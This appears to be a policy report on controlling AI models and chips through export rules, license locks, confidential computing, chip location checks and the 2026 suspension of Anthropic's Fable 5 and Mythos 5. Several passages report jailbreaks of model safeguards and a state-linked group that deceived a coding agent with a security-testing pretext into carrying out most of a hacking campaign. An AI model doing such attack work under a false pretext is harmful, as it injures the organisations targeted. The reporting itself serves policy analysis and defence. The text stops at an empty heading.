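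The diplomatic harm is easier to see, because allies complained before BIS had refused anyone a license. But the rule also limited their access to chips, so their complaints don't show how they would have reacted to controls on weights alone.

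## Copies locked to a key, an update or a particular machine

The January 2025 rule relied on guards, vetting and slow connections to keep approved holders from losing a copy. Software companies often let customers copy the files but make every copy depend on a key, an update or a particular machine. If the dependence is strong enough, a government can still withdraw the program after delivery.

### Chip-design software

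A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand, so they describe what the chip should do and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the description into a layout. Three suppliers dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both from California, and Germany's Siemens, which bought an American EDA firm in 2017.

An EDA program usually checks with a license server on the customer's own network before it starts. The server holds a file from the vendor that lists the programs the customer may run, how many people may use them at once and when the license ends. The vendor signs the file so that the customer can't alter it, and ties it to that server's hardware. Licenses commonly last two or three years.

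Updates matter because chip factories keep changing their processes. A factory gives designers a process design kit, a set of files that describe the transistors it can make and the rules a layout must follow, such as the minimum distance between two wires. An engineer with an old version of the software can still design chips for an old process but may be unable to check a design for a new one. A mistake found only after manufacturing can cost millions of dollars.

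The factory files also give the factory some control. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can withhold its files even from a customer that has working software. But SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, writes its own files and has a strong incentive to share them with Chinese designers.

In May 2025, BIS used this dependence against China. It sent each of the three suppliers an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a new regulation. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) notes that BIS had traditionally used these letters to name particular customers. This time it treated China as an unacceptable diversion risk and required a license for EDA sales to any Chinese company. Much of the software normally needs no license for China.

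Siemens's letter was dated May 23. Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2 as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earth exports. Synopsys then began restoring access to the restricted products. Hemmelgarn (2025) announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* that Siemens had restored full access and resumed sales and support.

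Chinese customers therefore went five or six weeks without new purchases, technical help and some downloads. Engineers with valid keys could probably keep using the software they had already installed. If licenses last three years and their end dates are spread evenly, only about 3 percent would have run out in five weeks, compared with a third in a year. The letters were in force too briefly to show how well Chinese companies could manage without renewals. But they disrupted plans for new chips, and Synopsys later cited the disruption as one reason for disappointing sales.

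Some users get around the keys. In lawsuits filed in 2017 and 2019, Synopsys accused Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, and InnoGrit, a storage-chip company with operations in Shanghai, of running its programs with counterfeit keys. Vendors can sue only companies they can identify and bring to court, so these cases give little idea of how common unlicensed copies are in China. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on manufacturing has good reason to pay for software with current files and support. A military laboratory may need the support just as much, but it has less to fear from a lawsuit.

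Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, is a longer test than the May letters. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and the American EDA companies stopped supplying it. In March 2023 Huawei said that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometers and above. Leading factories had introduced 14-nanometer chips almost a decade earlier. That August Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, about five years after the first phones with such chips.

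Huawei has not explained what software it used for that processor. It may have kept using old licensed versions, obtained unlicensed ones or relied on its own tools. Four years without official updates did not stop it from designing a fairly advanced chip. The lack of updates may have slowed it down, but Huawei also had to wait for a Chinese factory that could make the chip, so the five-year gap doesn't measure the effect of the software controls.

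China's largest EDA company, Empyrean, is strongest in software for analog chips and display panels. Its tools cover less of the work on the most advanced digital chips. Chinese designers who had put off switching because the American products were better learned that they could lose those products within a day.

### How Cadence supplied a military university

A lock on software enforces a tier only if the seller refuses to open it for excluded customers. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. Its customer was China's National University of Defense Technology, which develops supercomputers that American officials believe support nuclear explosion simulations.

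BIS put the university on the Entity List on February 18, 2015. That day, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer warned employees that sales to the university would now require a license. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary then exported design tools to the university at least 59 times without one. They sold to it under an alias, Central South CAD Center. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the alias in English and to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters.

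University staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals, and employees of its subsidiary installed hardware on the campus. The locks worked as designed, but people who earned sales commissions hid the customer's identity from Cadence's compliance staff. Bacic (2025), in *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, puts the sales at $45.3 million between 2015 and 2021. Cadence's penalties came to more than $140 million, about three times the value of those sales.

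Cadence ended its business with the alias in September 2020 but let a closely connected chip company, Phytium, take over the contracts. It stopped supplying Phytium in early 2021, shortly before BIS put that company on the Entity List too. After that, neither customer could get official updates, though they presumably kept the files they had already downloaded. Cadence's emails and sales records also showed investigators in detail who had received what.

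### Locking model weights to a chip

A license key protects a program that runs on a computer the customer controls completely. Model weights need stronger protection, because anyone who can read them can copy them and run them elsewhere with ordinary software. Confidential computing is meant to provide that protection by using special hardware to hide data from the computer's owner, even while the computer is processing it.

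Suppose an American lab wants to put a closed model in an Indian company's data center in Mumbai. The process has five steps, each of which requires the lab to trust someone:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and sends the file to Mumbai. Anyone can copy the file, but it is useless without the key, which stays on a key server. The lab has to trust whoever runs that server, so it may prefer to run the server itself in the United States.
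2. The data center starts the lab's software in a protected part of the machine that its own staff can't read. The hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the software, which changes if anyone alters the program. The lab has to trust the companies that designed the hardware, usually Intel or AMD for the main processor and Nvidia for the AI chips.
3. The key server sends a random number. The chips return it in a signed report that also contains the fingerprint and proof of their identity. This is called attestation. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The lab has to trust the chipmakers to protect the secrets behind these signatures.
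4. The key server checks that the chips are genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved version of the software. If so, it sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open. The lab has to trust the people who maintain the list of approved versions.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering questions. The lab has to trust its own software, because a bug could let the weights out along with the answers.

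The lab doesn't have to trust the Indian company's system administrators, who could copy an unencrypted file in minutes. It can also withdraw access by setting the key server to refuse the next request. But a machine already running has the key, so the lab's software should stop and erase the weights unless the server renews its permission at set times. With daily renewals, access would end within 24 hours of the lab's decision to withdraw it, and after 12 hours on average. If India moved to a lower tier, the encrypted file would still be in Mumbai, but the company could no longer decrypt it.

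With short renewal periods, a failure at the key server could stop every customer's model, and a foreign government may not want a hospital system to depend on daily permission from the United States. A site with no outside connection would need a much longer period.

The loss of speed is fairly small. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, reported in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 chip lost less than 7 percent of its speed on most language-model queries, and almost none with larger models. Most of the loss came from moving data between the main processor and the AI chip, which requires extra encryption. Nvidia claims its newer Blackwell chips run almost as fast with the protection as without it. Both companies benefit from reporting low figures, but customers can check them by running the same model both ways.

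Microsoft has rented out protected H100 machines since September 2024. In August 2025, Google released a version of its Gemini models that customers can run in their own buildings, even without an internet connection. This version uses Nvidia's confidential computing to protect the customer's data and the model. Anthropic published a design for protecting its own models that summer but presented it as research. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 AI chips, which is useful because the largest models need many chips at once.

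Most customers buy confidential computing to keep their data private from a cloud company, which is easier than protecting weights from the machine's owner. Researchers have broken such protections when they had physical access to the hardware. A host state that owns the building could have that access for months, bring in specialists and keep the lab's inspectors out. It would need to succeed only once, because decrypted weights can be used without the key server.

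Confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest employee or a remote hacker, but poorly against a determined host government. The lab could hire its own guards and install sensors that shut the machine down when someone opens it. This would help against burglars, but a government can order the guards to leave. Even if the lab doesn't need to trust the company that runs the building, it still has to decide which countries it trusts to host the machine.

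Locked copies would all rely on the same few kinds of chip, so one flaw could affect all of them. In the earlier example, good security at 50 foreign data centers cut the yearly chance of any leak to about 10 percent. A 3 percent yearly chance that someone found such a flaw would raise the total to about 12 percent. Excluding more countries would do little to reduce this shared risk, because a thief needs only one machine on which to use the flaw.

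### Checking where a chip is

The key server could also require proof that a chip is in an approved country before releasing the weights. Governments are more interested in using location checks to catch smuggled chips, but the method is the same.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a system that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometers is:

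100 × t

Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers, assuming the signal travels by fiber. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 kilometers. Beijing is about 4,300 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 43 milliseconds by fiber. Congestion or an indirect route can also slow a reply from a chip that hasn't moved, so a slow reply calls for further checks but doesn't prove smuggling.

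AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia could add location verification with a firmware update because its chips already have the necessary hardware. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a warehouse in the Vietnamese border town of Mong Cai or in one across the river in China.

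The method also depends on a secret key that proves the chip's identity. If someone with physical access extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. They correctly recognized up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

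### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a version in the House. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in 2025 would have barred covered chips from leaving the country unless they had a mechanism that permits location verification.

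The bill has since become more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The revised text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among software, hardware and physical methods, including periodic inspections. The department would have a year to require one of them for advanced chips sent abroad, up from 180 days in the original bill. Companies would also have to report tampering and any failure to confirm that a chip had not gone to a prohibited country.

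Supporters argue that BIS has too few people to trace chips through shell companies that disappear after a sale. Continued checks after delivery would show which chips had gone missing, and investigators could start with the buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, points out that prototypes already work on H100 chips. It also objects to the industry's demand that the technology be proven at global scale before it is required, since companies have little reason to deploy it that widely without a requirement.

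The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and warned that they could weaken foreign customers' trust in American chips. Trade associations have also pointed out that some data centers have no internet connection, so their chips couldn't respond to a landmark server. Nvidia made a broader objection in August 2025, when it rejected hidden ways to control its chips remotely, calling them "dangerous vulnerabilities" (Taipei Times, 2025).

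Nvidia's later actions make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster says company representatives told him privately they could track chips, though they put nothing in writing. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool called Fleet Intelligence for foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips. The tool can verify a chip's identity and location for BIS audits. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips but has not said when the requirement will start.

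The objection that tracking is untested against people who want to cheat still applies to Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that collects data from its servers and sends it to Nvidia. The tool works with the older Hopper chips, including the H100, but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An honest company can use it to show that its chips are in place, but a smuggler could leave it off, so its value depends on whether Nvidia or BIS investigates chips that stop reporting.

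Tracking also adds work for legitimate sellers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin that new export rules had already put customers who had passed background checks through another layer of compliance. He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it would help those customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

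Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the final package, although it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If the deadlines in the March text survive, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips when someone exports, reexports or transfers them, so it might not cover chips already installed abroad until they changed hands.

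Inspections and location checks can reveal that a chip is missing, but they don't stop it from working. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, and he plans a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip. That requirement would give the government the same kind of power over chips that a renewable key gives it over software. It would also strengthen foreign buyers' fears about American chips, because a country that moved to a lower tier could lose the use of chips it had already bought.

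## Hosted models: licensing access instead of copies

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, customers have no copies for it to lock. Users can send the model a question or some code directly, and they receive only the answer. Other companies' software can do the same through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to send requests to another. Most people use the leading closed models in one of these two ways.

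### What the provider keeps

Because every request passes through its computers, the provider can refuse a customer, record what customers ask and close an account at any time. Anthropic planned to use these powers when it released its Fable 5 model in June 2026. It expected people to sometimes "jailbreak" the model, meaning get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to watch for successful ones and shut them down quickly. It kept customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, although it knew it would lose some goodwill by doing so.

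The provider can also improve the safeguards for everyone at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to foreign users on July 1 with tighter restrictions. Meta could not have done this with the leaked copies of LLaMA, because anyone who had one could keep using the old version.

In the leak model, hosting reduces the number of holders to one, or to a few data centers under one company's control. If each holder has a 2 percent yearly risk of a leak, going from forty holders to one cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 55 percent to 2 percent. If someone stole a copy, the provider would still lose all control over it. Closing a customer's account also can't take back the answers they already have, which may include working attack code or enough examples to help train an imitation.

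Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends restricting access at inference, when a trained model answers requests, as one of several layers of control. According to the paper, people are likely to get around any single control.

### Checking who is using a model

To apply a country tier to hosted access, a provider has to find out each user's location, identity and nationality, and who owns the company they work for. Location is the easiest to check, because an internet address usually shows which country a request comes from. It is also one of the easiest to fake, since a virtual private network can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. Asking for a passport or company registration is harder to get around, but a dishonest customer can use someone else's identity or set up a company with a hidden owner.

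Nationality is harder because most online services have never needed to know it, and a user's location is weak evidence of it. US export rules generally treat people as foreign unless they are citizens, permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. A British engineer in Boston on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, while a French citizen with a green card is not, even if they work at the same company and use the same account.

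With business customers, the provider may know the company but not the person typing. Anthropic's partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, covers 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Other customers build the model into their own products, so the person using them may have no account with Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

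Even a fairly accurate check makes many mistakes on a popular service. Suppose a model has 200 million users, 10,000 of whom belong to an excluded tier. A check that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everyone else would let 500 excluded users through and block about 2 million legitimate ones. If the model has only 150 customers, all named organizations, staff can investigate each one.

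Those 500 users would still be worse off than people with a leaked copy, because the provider could find them later and close their accounts. A 2025 hacking campaign shows how this can work and how much damage may come first. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, but in September it detected a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored using its coding agent to try to hack about thirty organizations. The group told the model that the work was defensive security testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that this account comes from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified the campaign's success.

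### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict by June 2026. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic had also warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release.

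On June 9 Anthropic released two new models. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went only to partners in its Glasswing program, while Fable 5 was open to everyone. Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards to block hacking tasks. Anthropic said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

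At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required the company to get an individual license before exporting either model to any country or providing it to a foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. The requirement therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours.

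Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had told it only about a jailbreak of Fable.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

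Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. A security researcher who had reviewed the findings, quoted by the R Street Institute, also thought ordinary defenders would ask such questions. Hoefer mentions a third explanation, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

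The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and none of them explains well why the order covered all foreign persons. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal, and keeping a model from Russian intelligence does not require excluding a Canadian lawyer. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order also kept little from attackers, because that model remained available. The order's breadth makes more sense if officials believed Anthropic could not tell a Russian intelligence officer from any other foreign customer.

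More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. According to Mondaq, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not address Fable. For a few days, some organizations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable, the safer version, remained unavailable.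 This made some sense because officials could examine a short list of partners but not Fable's hundreds of millions of users.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). During its 18 days in force, the license requirement kept Fable from foreign adversaries, but also from every American who wanted to use it, including people trying to fix security flaws.

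### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert said the department had never used that power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mondaq found no precedent for using such a provision to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

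Either power applies only if the export rules cover the model and giving someone access to it counts as an export, reexport or transfer. Both points are open to dispute. The rules define "technology" as information required for developing, producing or using another item, and Lutnick did not say which item Mythos and Fable were required for. The January 2025 rule avoided part of this problem by listing model weights as technology.

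Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be trying to control. Each leads to a license requirement for different people:

| What the government treats as the export | Who would need a license to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach the files | Ordinary users never receive the weights, and some of the employees may be needed to fix the safeguards |
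| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | The provider has to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of American software |

He thinks the weights fit export law best. The government also has a reasonable argument about dangerous answers, because attack code sent to a foreign user is information that leaves the country. But most answers are nothing like attack code, so to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would need to show that Fable's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones. Whether they could was the main fact in dispute between Sacks and Anthropic.

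Older guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports the view that remote use is not an export. In an opinion of January 13, 2009, BIS considered companies that rented out computers for storing data and running programs. It found that providing computing capacity was a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). DeButts (2014) notes that this applies only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology along with the service.

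Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) explains that under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, only the customer could be the exporter. A customer who used a rented computer to send controlled blueprints abroad might break the law, but the company renting out the computer would not. BIS issued a second opinion on cloud computing in early 2011.

The third opinion is closer to a hosted model. In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) answered a question about an online store whose customers used complete programs on the seller's servers without downloading them. DeButts concluded that the three opinions together let companies provide software and storage this way to foreign customers without an export license.

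Unlike most of that software, an AI model may provide technical information that the customer never had. An accounting program, for example, rearranges figures that the customer has supplied. This difference supports controlling certain answers, but not treating a request for a recipe as an export. Companies have also relied on the opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

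The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported and the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control foreign customers' remote use of items covered by the EAR. The bill also suggests that BIS did not already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about powers an agency has.

No court has answered the question. Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), but dropped its suit after Anthropic restored foreign access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

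BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers extends its control over remote access mainly by restricting chip exports. It requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a foreign data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers computing used to train or supply models for such companies.

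The rule could restrict some hosted models. If an American lab used enough chips in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company, the data center might need a license. The new requirement would apparently not apply if the lab served the same company from Virginia, because no chip would have left the United States. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether a model's answer is an export. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without a new law.

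### Tiers that developers run themselves

Developers were already sorting users into tiers before the June directive. Anthropic divided access between Fable and Mythos based on what people could do with each model and how much the company knew about each user. A small business in Brazil could use Fable for ordinary programming, and American citizenship alone did not qualify anyone for Mythos. This kind of tier can keep the riskiest functions from unknown users without cutting off whole countries.

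OpenAI also released its next model in stages. On June 26 it said it had shown the model to the government and, at the government's request, would first release it to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 and describes the arrangement as an extension of the government's restrictions.

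It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI or the government was running that tier. Tech Policy Press calls the result a de facto licensing regime, in which American officials decide which models the public can use, which only approved users can use, and which no one can use. The June 2 executive order had been milder on paper. According to Compliance Week, it directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give them access to a model for up to 30 days.

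A developer can restrict access faster than a government because it sees the requests and controls the servers. It can close one suspicious account in minutes without cutting off other users. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep Fable available, and if Sacks's account is right, it refused to withdraw the model when the government asked. A letter from the Commerce Department overcame that refusal in one evening, and the requirement it imposed took two and a half weeks to lift.

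Developers can also restrict use more precisely, by removing one function, limiting how often a customer uses it or requiring more proof of identity for security work. These safeguards still block some legitimate uses and miss some harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable's restrictions too broad, and said that some narrow jailbreaks were unavoidable. The June directive was far less precise, although the exemption for named partners showed that the government could apply narrower restrictions when it knew who the users were.

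Unlike any developer, a government can apply the same rule to every company under its jurisdiction. If Anthropic alone removes a dangerous function, attackers can go to a competitor. The Commerce Department gave up much of this advantage in June by sending its letter to one company. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

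Neither kind of tier was very accountable. Developers choose their trusted partners privately, and a rejected customer usually has no right of appeal. People can sue the government, as Legion did, but Legion's case ended before a judge ruled on the main question. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the administration for choosing a voluntary framework and then, ten days later, using export controls, which the article calls the "least answerable instrument" available. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to stretch powers meant for other purposes.

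Hoefer suggests that the government publish a standard for which test results lead to which restrictions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests advanced models before release, but the government has published no such standard. With one, a company could learn before launch whether a model was likely to need a license, and a court could check whether officials had followed their own rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar two days before the directive. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for cyber, biological and other serious risks, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favoritism.

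### The allies' objection

Foreign governments and businesses, including those in countries normally in the top licensing tier, lost access to Fable without warning. Customers who used it through large cloud companies lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic, so switching cloud companies would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependence on American models is therefore a security risk for allies as well as adversaries. If a hospital or power company uses such a model to find flaws in its software, a decision in Washington can remove part of its defense within days.

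Hosting also gives the provider's home government a possible way to obtain customers' data, in addition to the power to cut off access. A foreign ministry that sends sensitive code to an American model has to trust both the company that stores it and the American authorities not to obtain it. The records used to enforce a tier therefore give some foreign customers a reason to avoid the service.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. For years, the United States deliberately made its GPS signal less accurate for civilians. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with the United States, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Allies may be less willing to trust an assurance about AI, since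 it would depend on private companies as well as the American government.

But a country can't copy the Galileo approach as easily for AI. A leading model becomes outdated much sooner than a satellite, and the cost of training one has been rising two- to threefold or more each year. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think most countries should keep using foreign models but prepare to lose access to them. They recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model stored and run within the country. They estimate that the computers for this fallback would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, while competing with the leading labs would cost billions.

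Some competitors saw an opportunity in the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as available across borders. Sakana, a Japanese lab, advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. The directive may have changed the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but the companies must already have built the models, since training one takes longer than a day.

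Their usage figures need similar caution. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June, and low prices are a simpler explanation for it. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. That is plausible, but the 18-day interruption is too recent for anyone to know how many will switch.

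The quality of the fallback depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe July 2026 tests in which the American and British governments compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never got the browser to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20. In ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, Kimi succeeded once and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to those models' full abilities. An ally with only Kimi could still get help with routine security work, but it might miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker could find.

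The case for keeping access revocable is also strong. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking abilities, then gave the public a version that it could monitor, correct and withdraw. If its only options had been to publish the weights permanently or limit the model to a few partners, it would very likely have chosen the partners. An ally that insists on a copy nobody can withdraw may therefore have to wait longer for a weaker model. This argument applies mainly to models that are ahead of the open ones, since withdrawing a hosted model achieves little when anyone can download an equally capable one.

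The allies' objection and this reply are partly about different powers. The allies object to losing access because of their nationality, with no evidence that they have misused it. Few governments would object if Anthropic closed a hacker's account or fixed a safeguard overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest agreements that would set published criteria for restrictions, require consultation beforehand and keep access open for allied cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A bilateral agreement like this would still let the provider stop abuse quickly. But to honor it during an emergency, the provider would have to know which accounts belonged to those users before the order to restrict access arrived.

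Even with an agreement, a later administration could put its own security first. An open-weight fallback reduces that danger but has political risks too. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open models as useful for cyber defense. China could also stop its companies from publishing future models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep the weights on their own computers, so that a later ban on downloads would not remove them.

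## How rivals obtain an equivalent without the licensed copy

Anyone who can build or download an equivalent model doesn't need a leaked copy of the licensed one. A company can train its own model, use better algorithms to train it for less, or train it on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Most developers probably combine these methods. If one of them publishes its weights, the model is as available to the countries a licensing tier excludes as it is to allies who want protection from a cutoff by Washington.

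A licensing tier on closed models can therefore delay rivals by at most about the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones, even if nobody steals a copy.

### Training a model independently

To train a language model, a company collects trillions of words of text and code, has the model predict each piece from the ones before it, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. It then trains the model further on worked examples and on problems whose answers a computer can check. The basic methods are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Chinese developers describe much of their own training in technical reports. An excluded company is more likely to lack computing power, or staff who know which methods work on a very large scale, than knowledge of the basic methods.

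Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates how much computing was used to train many models and scores them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 126. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 and scored 148. Moonshot built a much better model with a little over a quarter of the computing. Both models were trained with well under the 10^26 operations at which the January 2025 rule on model weights would have applied.

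### How fast training gets cheaper

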